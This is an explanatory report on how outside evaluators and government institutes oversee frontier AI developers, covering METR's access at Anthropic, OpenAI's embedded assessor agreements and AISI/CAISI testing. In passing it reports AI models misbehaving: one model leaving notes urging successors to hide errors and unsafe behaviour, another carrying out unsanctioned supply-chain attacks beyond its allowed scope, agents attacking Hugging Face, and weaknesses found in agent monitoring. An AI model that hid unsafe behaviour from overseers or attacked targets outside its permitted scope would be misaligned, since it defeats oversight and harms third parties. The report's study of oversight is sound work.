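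Anthropic gave METR most of the data it asked for, including test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, records of how efficient Anthropic's training methods were, and internal surveys. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on a wide range of topics, excluding the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers spent much of their time collecting data, analysing it and commenting on METR's work. METR considered them the best-informed people at the company on this question, but their role also meant that METR relied heavily on the people it was checking.

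The central calculation used an index that Anthropic maintains, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025:

- The later rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- At 1.9 times the old rate, twelve months bring as much progress as about 23 months did before. At the ends of the interval, the figure is 18 or 34 months.

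After weighing the rest of the evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because METR had access to newer, unreleased models and included them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October, so some of METR's data was only weeks old.

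The cause of the acceleration was harder to find. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. Its best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 2, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 without AI. Most of the help came from AI that assisted human researchers, but METR saw signs that models working on their own would soon contribute more.

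Anthropic's employees estimated a far larger effect in informal Slack polls, saying that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

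METR found no significant bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, but it said it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. It also cautioned that the index may exaggerate progress on messier work, because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that the earlier rate of progress may have been unusually low. The findings could also understate progress, for example if some growth rates have risen again very recently.

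### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed, in METR's words, "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The argument is plausible, since a detailed account of how to double the speed of AI research would be useful to anyone who wanted to do it. But readers cannot tell whether each missing passage would have helped a competitor or merely embarrassed Anthropic, which planned to sell its shares to the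 public later that month.

The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Readers most need the evidence there, because the danger of a runaway acceleration depends on whether something will slow it down, and METR itself was unsure. Thezvi praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress demand the full report. The Supreme Court let the IRS read an auditor's private papers in *Arthur Young*, which is a precedent for giving a public authority information that the public doesn't get.

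Under the terms of 15 October, Anthropic would have to fit each redaction into one of the agreed categories, but it is unclear how much of the missing material would qualify. Model architecture is one category, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and many facts about what makes training more efficient could count as architecture. The embedded team's first report will be a better test of the new terms than the November report was.

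Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that on her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed it. McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, promised a report on where the company stands relative to the threshold. The official judgement will therefore come from inside the company, and METR has no power to overrule it.

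### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR also published a separate document about Anthropic on 5 November. Anthropic regularly writes reports on the risks of its models, and METR reviews some of their chapters. In these reviews METR judges an argument that Anthropic has already made, whereas in the investigation it gathered evidence to answer its own question.

In May METR (2026) reviewed the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work.

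In its August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this judgement than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains. METR published reviews of two chapters of the report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings (20 October) and one on automated research (5 November). For the review on automated research, METR read a private version of the report and other unpublished data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

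METR compared Anthropic's progress with its earlier progress, while Anthropic compared its progress with what it would have achieved without AI, so METR's headline figure does not by itself contradict Anthropic's claim. By METR's rough figures, the rate of progress is 2 with AI and 1.2 without it, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, less than double. The real factor may be higher, because AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period. The charge of understatement therefore depends on METR's reading of the unpublished material, which the public cannot repeat.

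These reviews are useful evidence about the pressure on METR, which criticised Anthropic sharply in May and still received more access in August and October. In March, a METR employee had also reported several new weaknesses after spending three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents. Anthropic seems willing to tolerate criticism of its reasoning and safeguards, but it is unclear whether it would tolerate a finding that stopped the launch of a profitable model.

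Some critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that METR is too close to Anthropic to be independent because both have ties to the AI safety movement. The November report doesn't settle the dispute. It embarrassed Anthropic in one respect, but it also supported Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up dangerously, which is what Sacks would expect from two organisations with the same outlook. However, the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, so its members did change their minds on that point. The best reply to Sacks would be a similar investigation by people who don't share METR's worries, if Anthropic let them in.

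### Resident inspectors in banks and nuclear plants

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. A bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, so examiners work on site to notice dangerous bets in time. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect.

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency hires the examiners for national banks and assigns each one to a bank. It pays them from fees that the law requires the banks to pay. Examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing them is a crime. The agency can fine a bank, order it to stop a practice, or remove its executives.

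Nuclear power stations are a closer match for the desk and employee access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually keeps two resident inspectors at each American plant. Federal rules require the plant's operator to give them a rent-free office and the same immediate access as its regular employees. The operator's staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming.

| | METR's team at Anthropic | Resident examiner at a US national bank | Resident inspector at a US nuclear plant |
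|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Anthropic chose METR | The regulator | The regulator |
| Who pays | METR's donors, with free use of models from developers | The regulator, from compulsory fees on banks | The regulator, mostly from compulsory fees on the industry |
| Who grants access | Anthropic, voluntarily | The law | The law |
| Who controls publication | METR, subject to redactions in agreed categories | The regulator, which keeps examination reports confidential | The regulator, which publishes most reports |
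| Who can punish or dismiss | Anthropic by withdrawing access, donors by ending grants | The regulator as employer | The regulator as employer |

METR's one advantage over the bank examiner is that it can tell the public what it found. An examiner doesn't need to, because the regulator can force a bank to change. METR can't force Anthropic to change, so it influences the company mainly by publishing, and each redaction reduces its influence more than it would reduce a bank examiner's.

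METR's team is also smaller than those that examine large banks. In comments published by Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them. He predicted that METR's team of six will spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents and that something important will go unread. Krell still preferred the arrangement to having none, and John Strand, who owns another security firm, called it the best news he had seen all week.

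More examiners might not be enough. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades in London while dozens of government examiners were working in its offices. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had withheld important information and that the examiners had not followed up on signs of trouble.

Capture is a known problem among bank examiners, though most of the evidence is individual cases. In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it supervised banks. He found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and that employees were afraid to contradict their superiors. Three years later the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner inside Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and the courts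 dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whose account was true.

The statistical evidence is better for smaller banks, where federal and state examiners often take turns. Sumit Agarwal and three other economists showed in 2014 that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners did. They found no sign that state examiners were lenient in the hope of a job at a bank. Concern for the local economy and differences in resources explained the gap better. These examiners mostly did not work inside a single bank for years, so the study cannot measure the effect of being based there. It does show that examiners with similar powers rate banks differently depending on whom they answer to.

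Even a compulsory fee can give a bank some influence, because a bank can sometimes choose its regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis. Developers who choose among evaluators can also move to a more lenient one, without changing their legal form.

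Regulators try to keep inspectors from growing too familiar with the companies they inspect by rotating them. The NRC normally lets an inspector stay at one plant for no more than seven years. But in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, down to a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let the plant postpone a safety inspection, largely to spare its owner the cost. NRC headquarters made that decision, not the inspectors who worked at the plant. At METR, too, the leaders who negotiate with Anthropic over access for all of METR's projects may face more pressure than the six people with desks at Anthropic.

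## Four outside assessors inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would have them too, with "employee-like access". By the time OpenAI announced its first agreements two months later, Anthropic had already given six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessors.

Altman's phrase is a useful yardstick because most people know what an employee can do. A safety researcher at OpenAI can read what colleagues write on the company's internal messaging system and ask an engineer about a strange result without first getting permission. METR was more specific in October, in a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It said that evaluators who experiment on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and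 infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

### Two arrangements from the summer

METR had already worked inside OpenAI under two separate arrangements before Altman made his pledge.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises. METR takes no fee for such work. OpenAI first let the three in for two days and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had at most 18 working days between them and far more material than they could read. OpenAI therefore influenced how carefully they could read by deciding how long they could stay. They admitted in their report that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong,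 overconfident or missing key details.

The other arrangement was a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August, for which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. The two could use OpenAI's internal code and documentation and talk to some of its technical staff, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report. A broad public summary came out ten weeks after the pilot ended, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it.

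METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions, so readers can't tell how much OpenAI removed. The two nonprofits did disclose the rule itself, and said they expected more transparency in future. They also reported OpenAI's assurance that it had fixed the problems affecting its working safeguards, but said they had not verified this.

### The agreements of November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to study models' alignment or the safeguards that should catch misaligned ones. It promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted by ITPro), depending on what each evaluation needs. This is a smaller promise than Altman's because it covers only "some of" those resources.

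Apollo is sending six people for four months. If all six work full time, they will have about 500 working days, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will look for attempts by models to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. There is some reason to expect such attempts. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during its training, advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

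Apollo largely chose its own questions. Six weeks before the agreement, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence before going on with its work:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring out any tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
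4. The company would detect the reasoning behind it.

The pilot examines the same four claims. OpenAI will provide relevant code and training data, records of the model's reasoning and rewards during training, and checkpoints (versions of a model saved along the way). Apollo will publish two reports.

Apollo and OpenAI have done joint research on how well OpenAI's training prevents scheming, so Apollo's staff know what to ask for. But they may also have grown sympathetic to their collaborators, which an accountant would call a familiarity threat. There is also a milder self-review threat, because they will be judging whether models still scheme after training methods that Apollo has already helped to test.

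METR's first assessment concerns OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. This training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, which can teach it to cheat. METR will examine a sample of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities, but only within this run and the access the two sides agree on. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October. The second assessment would test whether OpenAI's monitors recognise bad behaviour. Its scope was still under discussion when Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) appeared.

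Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published unusually detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, its staff will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by a trick). They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read those models' raw chains of thought. They can also review safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks, and that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

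Transluce has editorial control over its report, except that OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which includes most of what an embedded assessor sees. Transluce can tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do in the summer.

The other restriction, which bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, may hide more. OpenAI has already held back one successor to Astra over safety worries, and an alarming finding about a model like that would be kept secret from the public, much as under OpenAI's 2025 contract. However, the board's Safety and Security Committee will get the full, unredacted findings and could act on them.

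Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will monitor training runs and help debug them. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience.

### An employee reports a skipped test

Apollo's terms are the most detailed on what employees may tell an assessor. They would apply, for example, if an OpenAI engineer told one of Apollo's six researchers that the company had skipped a planned safety test.

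OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. So if OpenAI hasn't approved this engineer as a contact, it would presumably learn that the engineer wanted to talk. An engineer who remembers the three October dismissals might decide not to approach Apollo.

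If the engineer is on the list, Apollo can hear her out. But it must send any follow-up about confidential information through OpenAI, and it cannot publish what she said on her word alone. It needs one of two things:

- a formal attestation, in which OpenAI confirms the fact, or
- enough evidence of its own to establish the fact without her.

Independent proof that OpenAI skipped a test would be hard to get, because a skipped test leaves no results. Apollo would need to see the plan that called for the test and enough of the records to be sure that the results weren't filed somewhere else. Its access covers only certain models, periods and claims, so it may have no right to look if OpenAI skipped the test on a different model.

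Asking for an attestation is easier, but OpenAI would learn from the request that somebody had talked. If only two or three approved contacts knew about the test, the company could soon guess who it was. The engineer would also have little legal protection, because California's law does not cover reports to private evaluators.

The public may then learn quite different things, depending on OpenAI's answer and Apollo's luck with the records:

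| | Apollo finds independent proof | Apollo finds no independent proof |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI attests | Apollo can report the skipped test | Apollo can report the skipped test |
| OpenAI declines | Apollo can report the skipped test, though OpenAI may have the evidence redacted | Apollo can say that OpenAI declined an attestation and how this limits its conclusions |

OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information in any of these cases, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit protects findings better than the evidence behind them. For example, OpenAI could not remove the mention of the skipped test just because it was embarrassing, but it could probably remove a description of what the test measured, making it hard for readers to judge how much the omission mattered.

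The public is worst off if OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's allegation and Apollo has no proof. Apollo probably couldn't repeat the allegation, since the terms forbid it to publish information from such conversations. Readers would know that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but not whether it was a skipped test or a minor detail that OpenAI's lawyers had no time to check.

There are good reasons not to let assessors publish everything they hear. The engineer may be wrong, because another team may have run the test under a different name. She may also let slip a trade secret. Financial auditors collect written statements from management too, but under international auditing standards, an auditor who can't get certain basic statements from a client must decline to give an opinion on the accounts. Investors understand such a refusal and may sell their shares. Apollo can only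 explain a gap, which readers may ignore.

Transluce would have more options if it got the same tip about a model it was studying. It could request the records of the test, and it has promised to report which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It could also appeal to OpenAI's executives or go directly to the Safety and Security Committee. But if the test concerned an internal-only model, the committee might be the only body outside management to hear about it.

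### Measured against the pledge

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's Slack messages. In the example of the skipped test, a search of Slack might show within minutes whether engineers had discussed it, without anyone being named as the source. Von Arx also said that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Employees picked by the company may still do that, but probably less well, because the company shares many of those blind spots.

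Narrow access is a particular problem for Apollo's four claims. One of them is that a model never attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo might well find an example in a limited sample, which would refute the claim, but finding none would not show that it is true. Researchers at Nightingale have warned that Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

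Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly walking back. He argued that embedded auditing works only if the auditors have an employee's access and are not there to do one specific job. Korbak has reason to resent OpenAI, and the parent company of Mother Jones, another critic, is suing it over copyright. But Transluce, which accepted the terms, agrees that they fall short of employee-like access.

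At the end of September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo said that testing only the finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A day later, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights when announcing it. By 4 December, according to EconoTimes, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

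Accepting seems right to me, as it would for any evaluator in Apollo's position, but only if Apollo uses its right to describe the pilot's limits and does so forcefully. Its researchers will see training records that outsiders have rarely seen, and if they had refused, nobody independent might have examined those four claims. But OpenAI can now point to four respected assessors when anyone asks about outside scrutiny, which makes it harder for the next evaluator to hold out for better terms.

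OpenAI replied to the critics that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and help establish good practice. It added that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that they have a procedure for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the safety claims in question.

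Ahmad has a point. An assessor with one well-chosen question and the right training records may learn more than one with a month of unrestricted access to the company. OpenAI also has legitimate secrets, and some of these organisations work with its competitors. But the lack of standards is a weak excuse for failing to keep a promise that Altman made in his own words. METR and Apollo had both published proposals before OpenAI signed, and Anthropic's terms with METR were public.

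OpenAI said that the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord, which asks for independent assessments of safety controls. Thezvi thinks this is plausible but notes that the company did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord does not require employee-like access, so OpenAI can honor it and still break Altman's pledge. Thezvi still welcomes the agreements, because the partners are credible and nobody was forcing OpenAI to sign.

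### Is Goodfire an assessor or a contractor?

Goodfire's work looks much like a supplier's. Its researchers will use Goodfire's own platform to find undesired behaviour during training and help OpenAI correct it. During the collaboration they will publish some of what they learn, but they are writing mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi says this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI".

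According to the same blog post, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. If the report is right, Goodfire gave up a great deal of money to stay separate, which doesn't suggest it is eager to please OpenAI. But OpenAI could come back with a better offer, and Goodfire's owners would gain less from that if its researchers had fallen out with OpenAI. Accountants would call that possible gain a self-interest threat, even if nobody at Goodfire thinks about it.

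The job itself creates a larger problem than the reported offer. Someone who helps debug a training run can't give outsiders an independent opinion on whether the run went well. For the same reason, US law bars auditors from designing the financial systems of companies they audit.

So Goodfire is better described as a contractor, and that may be the more useful role for this job. If its tools reveal a bad tendency inside a model before the model acts on it, OpenAI can change the training at once, which would do more for safety than a critical report four months later. But OpenAI has announced Goodfire as one of four independent assessors, and the public should probably count only the other three as independent.

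### Who holds the five powers

OpenAI's role varies less between the four agreements than the assessors' freedom to publish does.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each member of the team | OpenAI |
| Who pays | Apollo generally charges the market rate; OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | METR's donors, with free use of models from developers | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | Unclear |
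| Who grants access | OpenAI, for agreed claims, models and periods | OpenAI, within one training run | OpenAI, which decides on each further request | OpenAI |
| Who controls publication | Apollo, subject to redactions and the rule on attestation | METR, subject to redactions | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models | Goodfire publishes some findings; the rest go to OpenAI |
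| Who can punish or dismiss | OpenAI by not renewing, investors | OpenAI by not renewing, donors | OpenAI by not renewing, donors | OpenAI by not renewing, investors |

OpenAI approves individual staff, which gives it more control over appointments than choosing an organisation alone would. In Transluce's case, it can screen people for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, since a company would be foolish to give its training records to someone about to join a rival. But it is odd for OpenAI to decide whether its own assessors have a conflict of interest, because the conflict that should worry the public is too much sympathy for OpenAI, which OpenAI has no reason to screen for.

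Three of the four also hope for more from OpenAI. Transluce intends to return in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, and to study how the company uses test results in deciding whether a model is ready for release. METR has yet to settle the scope of its second assessment. Apollo wants its pilot to lead to wider rights. None of these plans was final when OpenAI announced the agreements, so each evaluator will write its first report while OpenAI is deciding how much to let it see next time. Apollo's complaint in December, before it had published either of its reports, is an early sign that evaluators can resist the pressure this creates.

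## Government testers in Britain and the United States

Taxpayers pay the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so neither body needs fees from developers or grants from donors. But both need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, so AISI may need the US government's permission too.

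### Two offices without a law of their own

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Department of Commerce. Neither has its own statute, so a British minister could close AISI or change its mission without a vote in Parliament. In the US, some lawmakers had drafted legislation to make CAISI permanent, but none had passed by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

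AISI's director answers to ministers through the department, and the ministers answer to Parliament, whose committees can question them and their officials. CAISI's director answers to the head of NIST and, above them, to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Congress approves its funding and can call officials to testify.

AISI has had far more to spend than CAISI. In 2025 AISI said it had £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on CAISI's predecessor in 2024. CAISI makes up some of the difference by bringing in evaluators from other agencies.

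| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The British government | The Commerce Department, with the White House able to object |
| Who pays | British taxpayers | American taxpayers |
| Who grants access | Developers, voluntarily, and reportedly at times the White House | Developers, voluntarily |
| Who controls publication | AISI, under ministers and its agreements with developers | CAISI, under the Commerce Secretary and its agreements with developers |
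| Who can punish or dismiss | Ministers, Parliament by exposing failures, developers by withholding models | The administration, Congress through the budget, developers by withholding models |

### Agreements with the developers

CAISI's predecessor signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the two older ones were renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. AISI's arrangements are voluntary, as CAISI's are. Microsoft reached one with AISI at about the same time as its American agreement, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

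Governments can offer developers tests that draw on secret knowledge about weapons or hacking, which private evaluators mostly can't. CAISI's experts can use such knowledge when they test models in classified environments. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

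The public has seen few of those results. CAISI described the purposes of the agreements, such as sharing information and encouraging "voluntary product improvements", but did not explain who decides what to publish or whether a developer can demand redactions. Transluce has told the public more about its terms with OpenAI than the US government has about its own agreements. Freedom of information laws cover both CAISI and AISI, but exemptions for trade secrets and national security are likely to apply to much of this work.

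Unlike METR's staff, AISI's are civil servants, so they cannot publish a report that their minister has forbidden, even if the developer has no objection.

### Who published the results, and when

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser and other software for its user. CAISI had early access to it and continued testing after the launch. It found two security flaws and told OpenAI, which says it fixed them within one business day. OpenAI and CAISI each made this public on 12 September, and AISI published a post about its own work with OpenAI and Anthropic the next day.

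This was good for users, and it is normal to keep a security flaw secret until it is fixed. But the accounts described a success for everyone involved, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a finding is unwelcome.

AISI's work on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra is a harder case. AISI tested Astra before its public release. OpenAI gave its own account first, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which is dated 3 September and has sections on AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor it. AISI published a separate report 25 days later, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

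AISI ran simulated hacking tests to see whether Astra would attack targets outside the exercise. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say which targets were in scope. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, and acknowledged that Astra might have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

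AISI published an embarrassing number about OpenAI's flagship model in this report, whatever say OpenAI had over it. The two continued to cooperate afterwards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, covers a newer version, again with its safeguards disabled. A single case can't rule out that AISI has softened other reports, but this one is better evidence of its independence than the ChatGPT Agent case.

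The timing is less reassuring, because the developers of Astra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had a government's findings before release, while the public got the government's own report only afterwards. Organisations could begin using Astra in early September but had only OpenAI's account of AISI's tests for most of that month. The British and American institutes published their joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, about four weeks and two weeks after the respective releases.

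### The models AISI did not get

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, although it had given American testers access. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to the model.

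Three weeks later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had nonetheless tested Astra before its public release, so either the policy allowed foreign testing once American testers had finished, or officials had applied it inconsistently.

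AISI published its critical report on Astra six days after those launches, when it had good reason to worry about its access. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name the others. He was confident that access would continue but said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

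Britain has no leading developer of its own, so even a British law requiring access might not help much. A company could respond by releasing its model later in Britain, or the US government could tell it not to comply. AISI's bargaining power comes mostly from being useful to developers. It finds flaws they want to fix, and a favourable mention of its tests makes a system card more convincing. Because its access depends largely on this usefulness, AISI has a reason to prefer work that developers will find useful.

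### A voluntary framework with the NSA in charge

Neither government has acquired a general power to demand unreleased models. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which appears in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), comes closest to creating a routine for it:

1. Agencies develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack.
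2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government must accept terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

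The order expressly rules out using this section to require developers to get a licence or approval for new models, so a developer can decline to take part in the process.

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measurements or when companies would start using them. NIST, whose CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations, is only one of the bodies the agencies must consult in designing the framework.

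The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, while the agencies still make the final decision. The centres do not rely on developers' money, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. However, using them would take extra time, and they would be less independent of the NSA than of developers, because they already work for the defence department, to which the NSA belongs.

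Some members of Congress support the proposed FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act, which would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express. In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) states that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has a legal power to demand access to models.

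### New names and other jobs

In 2025 politicians changed the missions of both institutes, each of which had been called an AI Safety Institute. In February Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the British institute's name and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. Ministers who want a company's help and investment have a reason to avoid quarrelling with it, although AISI's reports since then give little sign that ministers have passed this reluctance on to the institute.

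In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that regulation had been "used under the guise of national security". Tom's Hardware judged that the institute's main work, testing models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, remained largely the same. But Lutnick also made CAISI industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, and told it to guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. Accountants would call this an advocacy threat, because CAISI must defend the companies whose models it tests.

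That conflict is easiest to see when CAISI tests foreign models. In September 2025 it published an unfavourable comparison of DeepSeek's Chinese models with American ones, and Lutnick promoted it as proof that American AI dominates. The measurements may be sound, and other researchers can check at least the DeepSeek results because anyone can download its models. But when CAISI tests an unreleased American model, outsiders often can't repeat the test or even learn that it took place.

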